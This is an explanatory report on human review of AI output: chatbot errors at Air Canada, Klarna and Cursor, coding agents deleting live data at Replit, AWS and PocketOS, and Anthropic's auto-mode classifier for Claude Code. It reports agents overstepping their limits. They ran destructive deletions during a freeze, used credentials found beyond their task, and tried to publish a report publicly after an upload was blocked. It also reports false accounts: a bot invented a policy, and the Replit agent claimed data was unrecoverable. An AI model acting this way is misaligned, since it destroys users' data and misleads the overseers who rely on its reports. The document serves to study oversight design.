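An honest publisher can comply with the European rule by adding one line of text, which leaves the errors in place. The Post labelled its podcast as a work in progress and still broadcast invented quotations. A label may still make readers more cautious or embarrass a publisher into hiring an editor.

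As introduced in February 2026, a New York state bill called the New York FAIR News Act would require news organisations to label content made substantially with generative AI and to have a person with editorial control review it before publication. The review requirement would be workable for homepage summaries, but it could amount to a ban on tools like Report-Builder, because few publishers would pay an editor to read every answer that a subscriber requests.

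Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy*, which the journalism institute offers for newsrooms to adapt, allows some AI text, such as a chatbot's replies, to appear without prior human review. In return, the newsroom promises clear safeguards, a tool trained on verified material and regular monitoring by the editorial team. It also promises to build certain tools, including chatbots and summarisers, so that staff can turn them off. Report-Builder drew on Politico's own edited archive, but the only journalists who regularly monitored it seem to have been the staff who were trying to get it shut down.

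## Air Canada, Cursor and Klarna: automated replies to customers

Customer service chatbots write each answer for one person, as Politico's Report-Builder did, and usually no employee reads the answer first. Companies receive so many similar questions that they can save a lot of money by automating the replies.

### Why companies automate replies

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, published some of the best-known figures in February 2024. OpenAI's *Klarna* lists the first month's results for an assistant built on OpenAI's models. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time staff. It was available at any hour and in more than 35 languages. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers rated the assistant about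 as highly as they rated people. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year, or about $1.45 per conversation if the first month was typical.

Reviewing replies before they were sent would have used up part of that saving. At one minute per conversation, Klarna would have needed about 240 full-time reviewers, a third of the staff the assistant was supposed to replace. The delay would probably have mattered more, because a customer who writes in Finnish at 3 a.m. can't get an answer in two minutes if the reply has to wait for a Finnish-speaking reviewer.

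Klarna was also under pressure to cut costs. It began 2023 with steep losses and was reportedly considering a stock-market listing (Fortune, 2024). Other companies automate partly because their rivals do. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits.

Some of Klarna's gain came from answering very simple questions. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gives the example "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" A program can look that up in the customer's account, so a reviewer can add little. A clearer payment page might have made the question unnecessary.

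### Klarna's return to human staff

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the cost-cutting had gone too far. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Klarna's reversal was smaller than it sounded. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reported that the new scheme started with two people, although Klarna hoped it would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced workers it still used. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first". The trade publication CX Dive (2025) reported that, by Klarna's count, the assistant was doing the work of 853 people by that November and had saved $60 million.

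It is unclear what had gone wrong with quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained that Klarna's assistant gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. A security executive quoted by Fortune blamed complaints about hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. But Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot in 2024, praised it for not hallucinating. He complained that it recited documents and quickly passed him to a person. The bot may have been fairly safe because it attempted so little. If so, the quality of Klarna's service depended heavily on the people who took over.

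The savings are also hard to find in Klarna's accounts. Customer service and operations cost $48 million in the second quarter of 2025, compared with $47 million a year earlier, according to Klarna's *Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025). In the third quarter, the cost rose 19% from a year earlier, from $42 million to $50 million, while revenue grew 26%. The assistant may have slowed the growth in costs without reducing them. These totals include more than chat replies, so they aren't enough to confirm or refute the $60 million figure.

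By February 2026 Klarna had settled on two levels of service. The assistant answers easy questions, and people provide what Siemiatkowski calls a "VIP experience". Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, quotes him as saying that "everyone who wants a human connection should get it". According to CX Dive, Klarna recruits some of these people from among its own customers, who log in for a few hours at a time, as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski says satisfaction with them is "through the roof".

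Klarna's customers can leave the automated service, but nobody approves what it tells them. The option to leave helps customers who can see that an answer is useless much more than those who believe a false answer that is stated confidently.

### What Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot's answer, which said that anyone who had already travelled and wanted the reduced rate should apply "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", using a refund form.

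This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which was not to give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the refund within a week and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot, but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

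Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada said that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure for the fare, and it denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer:

| Air Canada's argument | The tribunal's answer |
|---|---|
| It was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot | The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it |
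| Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site | Customers have no reason to know which part of a website is accurate, and shouldn't have to check one part against another |
| Terms in its tariff, the contract governing its tickets, protected it | Air Canada had not provided the relevant terms, so it had not proved this defence |

The tribunal member said Air Canada's first argument amounted to claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute that wording to Air Canada itself.

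He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it gave them untrue or misleading information, that it did so negligently, that they reasonably relied on the information, and that they lost money as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. It was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

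The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, which it calculated as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. Ivanova gives the sum as $880, roughly what Moffatt had claimed. The tribunal also seems to have made two mistakes. The two ticket prices in its decision add up to C$10 more than the total it used, and it overstated the cost of one discounted flight by another C$10. On its own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88.

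### Who pays for a false answer

Under the ruling, a chatbot's statement counts as the company's own. Air Canada may save money by publishing unchecked answers, but it has to cover a customer's loss when one of them is wrong. It was liable to Moffatt even though the chatbot's answer linked to the correct rule and both sides accepted that he was talking to software.

However, the company does not have to pay for every error. Negligence depends on whether it took reasonable care, so an airline that tested its bot regularly and kept records might have a defence that Air Canada lacked. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that submitted its contract terms might also do better. The tribunal didn't decide what reasonable care would involve, or say that a person must approve each reply.

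The chatbot may not have been a language model. Moffatt used it less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still chose from prepared answers. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law, which had dealt with pre-programmed tools. If Air Canada's bot was pre-programmed, a person had probably written the false answer, and the airline may have approved it. Everyone who asked the same question would then have received the same false answer, and someone could have found the error in an afternoon by comparing the bot's standard answers with the website.

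The decision is a weak precedent because small-claims decisions of this kind do not bind courts. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions, with Moffatt representing themselves and an employee representing Air Canada. The legal scholar Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis when he circulated it to colleagues, but he expected many similar cases (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Business Law Today also notes that it is not a court decision, but treats it as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. The tribunal's reasoning could persuade other judges because it applies an ordinary test of negligence and needs no special rule for AI.

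The sum is also too small to change much by itself. Moffatt pursued Air Canada for 15 months over C$650, and most people would probably have given up. If one misled passenger in 20 pursued a similar claim to the end, each false answer would cost the airline about C$41 on average, while costing the passenger C$650. The bad publicity hurt Air Canada much more than the award did, and the airline could have avoided it by paying the refund when it admitted the mistake.

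### How one Cursor email became a public event

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed Cursor's support and quickly got a reply from a chatbot named "Sam", which said Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", although Cursor had no such rule.

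The reply was easy to believe because it explained exactly what the user had seen and came from the company's own address under the human first name Sam. CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica report, notes that the user did not suspect that Sam was an AI.

The user then described the exchange on Reddit, where other readers took it as official confirmation of a new policy. The private email could spread so widely because the supposed rule applied to every subscriber, and it directly affected the many programmers who switch between a desktop and a laptop all day. Some readers were also being logged out, which seemed to confirm the rule.

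Moderators deleted the user's post, but the story had also reached Hacker News. eWeek reports that Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy". The company apologised and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

eWeek describes Cursor customers threatening to cancel, while the AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* records that the reply "reportedly" led to cancellations. Neither gives a number. Someone who knew Cursor's policies might have prevented this by reading one sentence before it was sent.

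The label corrects the impression that Sam was a person and gives customers a reason to ask for confirmation, but it does not stop the bot from inventing another rule. Moffatt knew that Air Canada's chatbot was a chatbot and still believed it, and the tribunal found that reasonable. Accuracy probably depends more on what the bot is allowed to answer than on the label.

### What the published results measure

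Several companies have published results from automated customer service and from service in which a person still handles the case using AI tools. The figures below come from the companies themselves.

| Company | Arrangement | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, 2025 | AI handles two-thirds of inquiries | Response times 82% better; repeat issues down 25%; satisfaction "on-par" with people |
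| Lunar, a digital bank, 2026 | AI answers first and can pass the customer to a person | 80% of sessions end without a person; 70% of those get the top rating |
| L'Oréal, 2026 | Human advisers use AI tools | Time per case down 64% |

Lunar's head of technology, Rolf Njor Jensen, says that the AI's 70% rating is higher than the rating from when people answered everything. Andersen (2026) reports this under the headline *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* ("Customers like the AI's manner better than the human one"). But the two ratings are not comparable, because the AI's covers only the sessions it finished alone, which were presumably easier on average, while the older one covers all sessions.

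This could reverse the result. Suppose 80% of sessions were easy, and people used to get the top rating in 75% of the easy sessions and 40% of the hard ones. Their overall figure would have been 68%. An AI given only the easy sessions that got the top rating in 70% of them would look better than the staff while doing worse on the same questions. To find out which is better, Lunar would have to assign similar questions at random to the AI and to people.

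The table gives no error rates, and customer satisfaction is a poor substitute. Moffatt would have had good reason to rate Air Canada's chatbot highly on 11 November, because it had just promised a refund. The conversation would also have counted as one completed without a human agent. Klarna's drop in repeat issues is better evidence, since customers with an unsolved problem often write again, but it leaves out customers who give up or don't yet know that the answer was false.

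L'Oréal's figure suggests that a company can save much of the time without letting the AI answer alone. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that an adviser who wanted to send a customer a discount code used to click through about 15 screens in 10 minutes, and now types a prompt. Most of that saving came from removing the clicking, and the adviser can still catch mistakes. It is unclear how reliably advisers do so, and the same is true of doctors who approve AI-drafted messages to patients. A fair comparison would require checking a random set of replies, some sent with an adviser's review and some without, against the company's rules and the customer's account.

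### Approved answers, hand-over and samples

The most restrictive light gate limits the bot to text the company has approved. It suits questions with a standard answer, and Orosz's account suggests that Klarna's bot worked roughly this way in 2024. It would probably have prevented the Cursor reply, because the company would have had no approved text about a one-device rule. But customers get the generic answers Leggett describes, and have to wait for a person whenever the approved text doesn't cover their problem.

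Approved text can be wrong or out of date. Air Canada published two contradictory rules on its website, and a bot that accurately repeated one of them could still have misled Moffatt. The company has to keep one authoritative version of each rule and use it for both the bot and the web page. If the bot paraphrases approved text, the paraphrase also needs to be checked, because changing "before travel" to "within 90 days" makes a correct rule false.

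Handing refunds and policy questions to a person is more flexible. The software can use a classifier or search for words such as "refund" to decide which conversations to send to staff. At Klarna's 2024 volume, passing on another tenth of the assistant's conversations would have taken about 70 full-time staff, and probably more if those conversations were difficult. Having staff approve a drafted answer in one minute instead would have taken about 24 people. Klarna built its assistant to handle refunds and returns, so sending all of those to people would have removed much of its purpose. A company could let the bot explain a refund rule in approved words and leave exceptions to staff.

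The sorting has to cover the bot's draft as well as the customer's question. Moffatt asked about a discount, which would have triggered a rule on fares or refunds. Cursor's user reported an unexpected logout, which looks like a technical fault, and the policy appeared only in the bot's reply. Sorting incoming emails by subject might therefore have let the reply through, but a program that held any draft containing a new restriction, price or deadline could have caught it.

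Passing a customer to a person also works only if the person knows what the chatbot has said. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the booking and asked how large the discount would be. The representative quoted a fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that they mentioned the rule against applying after travel, and they may not have known that the chatbot had promised otherwise. If the representative had seen the chat, or if the airline had required them to state the deadline, the call could have corrected the error before Moffatt flew.

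Handing over to a person only when the customer asks has the same weakness. Klarna promises a person to anyone who wants one, but the customers who ask will mostly be those who are stuck or annoyed. Neither Moffatt nor Cursor's user had a reason to challenge the bot's answer when they received it.

Sampling transcripts takes little effort and can show recurring customer problems. Siemiatkowski wrote in 2025 that he and other managers listened to customer recordings every week and used them to change the product. This works well for finding common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If a bot invents a policy in one conversation in 1,000, someone who reads 200 random transcripts a week has an 18% chance of seeing a case that week. At Klarna's 2024 volume, the bot would mislead more than 500 customers in the same week.

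Companies can improve their odds of catching errors by choosing transcripts in which the bot stated a rule or promised money. They can also test the bot before customers use it. After every change to the bot or the rules, they could automatically ask it 200 questions about refunds, deadlines and account limits and compare its replies with the right answers. This would suit an error like Air Canada's, which might come up only after a death in a customer's family. It is less reliable for catching an invented rule like Cursor's, because the people writing the questions might not think to ask about a rule that did not exist.

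Klarna is now moving from answering customers to acting for them. On 17 November 2026 it gave a small group of users an assistant meant to help with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). Customers can check a booking before it is made if the software shows them the exact date, price and cancellation terms and waits for confirmation. The software should take those details from the booking system, because a customer who confirms the bot's own summary would approve any mistake in it.

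## Replit and Amazon: coding agents acting on live systems

A delete command from a coding agent takes effect within seconds, whereas a false answer from a customer service bot does no harm until somebody believes it. People can correct a post or apologise for an email, but they can restore deleted data only if a copy survives. Monitoring an agent, as many experienced users do, gives little protection against deletion because it happens too fast for them to interrupt.

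Developers normally reduce this danger by working on copies. They write changes on a development system and test them on a staging system, separate from the production system, which is the live version with customers' real data. To act on any of these systems, a program presents credentials, such as a password or a token (a string that serves as a password for software), and can then do whatever those credentials allow. A code freeze is a period in which a team agrees not to change the production system.

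### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, which its users call "vibe coding". In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app this way. Nine days into the work, Replit's agent deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

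Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so it was only an instruction to the model. Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a protective measure, which makes it sound like a software setting.

The agent could reach the live data because the test and live versions of the app used the same database. SaaStr says it never imagined they would. An agent building an app needs a database to experiment on, and the only one available held the real records.

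When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty and had broken an instruction to wait for human approval. Its account is weak evidence of why it acted this way, because a model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it describes the real cause.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, because it had "destroyed all database versions". He tried anyway and got the data back, but he could have lost it permanently if he had believed the agent. SaaStr calls the false claim deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so a bad guess would explain the claim equally well. The Stack points out that Replit's public quick-start guide described how to roll back an app, including its database. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

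Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and within days announced changes. Replit would give each app separate development and production databases, make restoring data easier, let the agent read the documentation, and add a planning-only mode in which users could discuss ideas with the agent without risking the code. SaaStr welcomed the separate databases but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. A user who wants the agent to fix one thing and leave the rest alone can't use a planning-only mode, because the agent has to change code to make the fix.

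Replit has since made the restrictions quite strict. According to its current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads live data through a copy it can't write to. When a user publishes a new version that changes the database's structure, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of the live system, and waits for the user's approval. The approval step still relies on the user's attention. If a user has renamed a column and doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks, the update drops that column's data.

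Separation took longer for some older apps. When users copied an app, the copy could share a database with the original, and Replit did not shut down these shared databases until June 2026.

In a forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds the separation "a little annoying" during rapid development. Others suggest pointing the live app at the development database, which would give the agent access to live data again.

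### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing to other companies. In mid-December 2025 one of its services failed in part of mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked the failure to Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes, uses and sells, and Amazon published a rebuttal. GeekWire reported both sides:

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
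|---|---|---|
| Scale | A 13-hour interruption, according to four people familiar with the matter | A "brief" interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, "specifically misconfigured access controls" |
| Second incident involving AI tools | Also at AWS | "Entirely false"; it happened elsewhere in Amazon |

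The two accounts of the cause are compatible. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that significant changes normally needed approval from several people. Somebody had given the engineer supervising Kiro overly broad permissions, and Kiro inherited them, so it could delete the environment without triggering the approval step.

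Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the live environment to fix a fault in it, but would probably have hesitated first. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

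Amazon says that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that it has since added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague must approve each change, or that a colleague must approve only the engineer's access to the production system, after which the engineer's agent could make changes without review.

The second episode, at Amazon's shop, affected the public much more. On Thursday 5 March 2026 a six-hour failure stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices. It was one of four serious incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's systems, reviewed the failures at a weekly meeting. A briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter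 of 2025 and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and none had involved "AI-written code". In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This doesn't fully contradict the briefing, because the briefing covered several months and an engineer can use AI to plan a change without using it to write code. Amazon also said that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is harder to accept because the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. The wiki might also have misled a person reading it directly, but that person would have been more likely to notice that it was outdated.

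The reports about new approval rules also conflict. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an email in which Treadwell reportedly planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, then described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, under which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

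Both could be true, because Amazon denied introducing approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, and a rule that covers every change to certain systems applies whether or not anyone used AI. The broader rule is also more practical. The engineer who followed the wiki's advice may have written the change by hand, and in that case a reviewer looking only for AI-written code would have let it pass.

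Amazon managers had set a goal for 80% of staff to use AI for coding every week and tracked progress closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Such a target rewards engineers for handing work to an agent but not for checking it. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

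### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the staging system. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

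Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and Crane didn't know it could also delete volumes. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, carried out the deletion immediately.

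On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping its customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday Railway recovered everything from separate disaster backups. Its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane had connected (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Most of the harm therefore came from the day and a half when nobody at PocketOS knew that a recent copy existed.

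Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the main facts, but the two disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they could not, and that each was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

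Railway also had protections that didn't cover the agent's actions. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions through the API took effect at once, because customers' automated scripts had always relied on the API to work that way. Railway's own AI assistant holds destructive operations for the user to review, but that check didn't apply to another company's agent using a valid token. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

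PocketOS had separate test and live systems, which Lemkin's app lacked, but the agent reached the live system with a credential that nobody had meant to give it. The agent's written rules didn't stop it either. It later quoted one that banned destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the rule's wording covered git, a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent had deleted the volume with an ordinary web request. A person would have understood that the rule was meant to protect databases too. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

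A television production may have had a worse loss in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

### Model error, excess access or missing approval

People who argue about these incidents tend to pick one cause. Amazon blamed permissions, Lemkin stressed the agent's disobedience and false report, and Crane was angriest about the missing confirmation. The record gives some support to all of these explanations in nearly every case:

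| Incident | The model erred | It had too much access | Nobody had to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | It ran destructive commands during a freeze | Test work used the live database | The user had demanded approval, but the software didn't require it |
| AWS, December 2025 | It reportedly chose to delete a live environment | Its permissions were broader than intended | Those permissions bypassed the usual sign-off |
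| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | It based advice on an outdated wiki | The agent's own access played no reported part | An engineer chose to act on the advice; it is unclear who else reviewed the change |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | A token for web addresses could delete volumes | The API required no confirmation |

Better models would make such errors rarer, though PocketOS was already using what Crane called the best model on sale. Even a low error rate leads to frequent mistakes when many developers use agents. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and makes a destructive mistake once in 100,000 actions. One developer would expect the first mistake after about 500 working days, and could reasonably conclude before then that the agent was safe. A company with 1,000 such developers would average two mistakes a day.

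Access is the most useful explanation for the three deletions, because changing it would have prevented each of them however the model behaved. It is the least useful explanation for the failure at Amazon's shop, because the tool there advised an engineer who was entitled to make the change. Only a second person, or a system that contained the damage, could have helped in that case.

### Limits on access compared with approval

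A limit on access, such as the one that stops Replit's agent from modifying the production database, adds almost no work per action and holds however many times the agent tries. Developers who approve many prompts, by contrast, tend to stop reading them. A limit would also have protected Lemkin better than a prompt, because he was building his app without a developer and might not have recognised a dangerous database command if Replit had shown him one.

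The main weakness is that operators often don't know what access they have given. Amazon's engineer had broader permissions than intended, and Crane stored a powerful token thinking it was a weak one. To limit an agent properly, an operator has to check every credential the agent could find on the computer as well as the ones it was given. Limits also get in the way of legitimate work, which tempts people to remove them, as in the Replit forum.

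Some agents' job is to change live systems. For them, approval is the better safeguard, but its value depends on what the approver sees. If Cursor had asked Crane whether it could delete a staging volume to fix a credential problem, he might well have agreed, since the request would have repeated the agent's mistaken belief. A confirmation prompt from Railway could have shown him that the volume held a production database in active use. Crane proposes requiring a person to type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email, so that the agent can't complete the step itself.

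Such a confirmation would take perhaps a minute, and a small company might delete a production volume only a few times a year. Confirming these deletions would take far less time than approving every command, and people would be more likely to take the requests seriously because they would be rare.

Approval rules also need access limits to enforce them. AWS already had a sign-off rule in December 2025, but the agent's permissions let it bypass the rule. xAI had the same problem with changes to Grok's prompt.

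A delay before permanent deletion avoids some of the difficulties of both. Railway's 48-hour window doesn't depend on judging whether a command is sensible, and it would have reduced PocketOS's lost weekend to a short interruption. Replit's *Data recovery* tools now offer something similar. They can restore a live database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on one of Replit's paid plans. These safeguards mostly require extra storage. But somebody has to notice the loss in time, and restoring data can't unsend an email or undo a six-hour outage in which shoppers couldn't buy anything.

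### What reinstated sign-off costs

Amazon does not appear to have published how much time its extra reviews took. Its managers clearly expected the reviews to slow work down, since Treadwell called the policy "controlled friction", and they limited the reset to 90 days and to the most important systems.

Suppose that each of the 335 systems had ten changes a week, that one review per change was already normal, and that a second took 20 minutes. The second reviews would take roughly 1,100 hours a week, or the time of 28 full-time engineers. Amazon could easily afford that, and a single six-hour failure of its shop probably cost it more than all 90 days of extra reviews.

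The delay could be a bigger burden than the labour. A change that waits half a day for a second reviewer may hold up other people's work, and urgent repairs wait in the same queue unless the rule exempts emergencies. Requiring a senior engineer's approval, as Treadwell's email reportedly proposed, would lengthen the wait because fewer people could approve changes. The workload also grows with the amount of code. If AI tools doubled the number of changes, Amazon would need 56 reviewers in this example, or the original 28 would have to read twice as fast.

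## Claude Code: permission prompts replaced by an automated check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every file change and command. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts by default with an automated check called auto mode. Anthropic has also measured how often people and the automated check each stop a dangerous command, which few operators have done for their own safeguards.

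### How users got around the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the original permission prompts "purposefully conservative". Their main drawback was that users could not give the agent a large task and walk away, because it would soon stop and wait for an answer.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

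The two percentages are weak evidence of that on their own, because most commands are harmless. Claude Code also lets users send a plan back with changes, so a user may reject a plan just to improve it.

Users' settings are stronger evidence, because they show people turning off the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules were narrow, but Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allowed any command and 43% for rules that allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, so the second kind of rule permits almost as much as the first.

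About 62% of users had bypassed the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic recommends bypassing them only on isolated systems where the agent can't damage anything important.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff, who use its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of them allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself that had its checks turned off.

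Independent research suggests that the problem isn't limited to careless developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, although they suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

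Clicking "don't ask again" turns one approval into a lasting rule. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that permission decisions depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired of the prompts.

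### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out how Claude Code handles each action:

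1. It first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. With a few exceptions, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without any check.
3. It sends everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to a second model, the classifier, which allows or blocks the action.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second runs only if the first would block the action, and it reasons through the same material before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

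The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't get the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to allow an action it should block. It also doesn't get the results that tools return. When Anthropic included both, the classifier was worse at catching an agent that had overstepped its instructions.

By default, the classifier blocks an agent from deploying to production, mass-deleting cloud storage, or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It is also meant to block an agent that runs into a login error and starts searching for other credentials, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did.

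Users can add to these limits during a conversation. If a user tells the agent not to publish its changes yet, the classifier treats this as a ban until the user lifts it. A code freeze is therefore better enforced than in the Replit case, where only the agent applied the instruction. But the ban can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

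Auto mode also suspends users' broadest allow-rules while it runs. Otherwise, a rule allowing every Python command would let the riskiest actions skip the new check.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

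After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. This keeps a mistaken classifier from stopping all work, but a user who clicks "yes" by reflex may approve an action the classifier has just blocked.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

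Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

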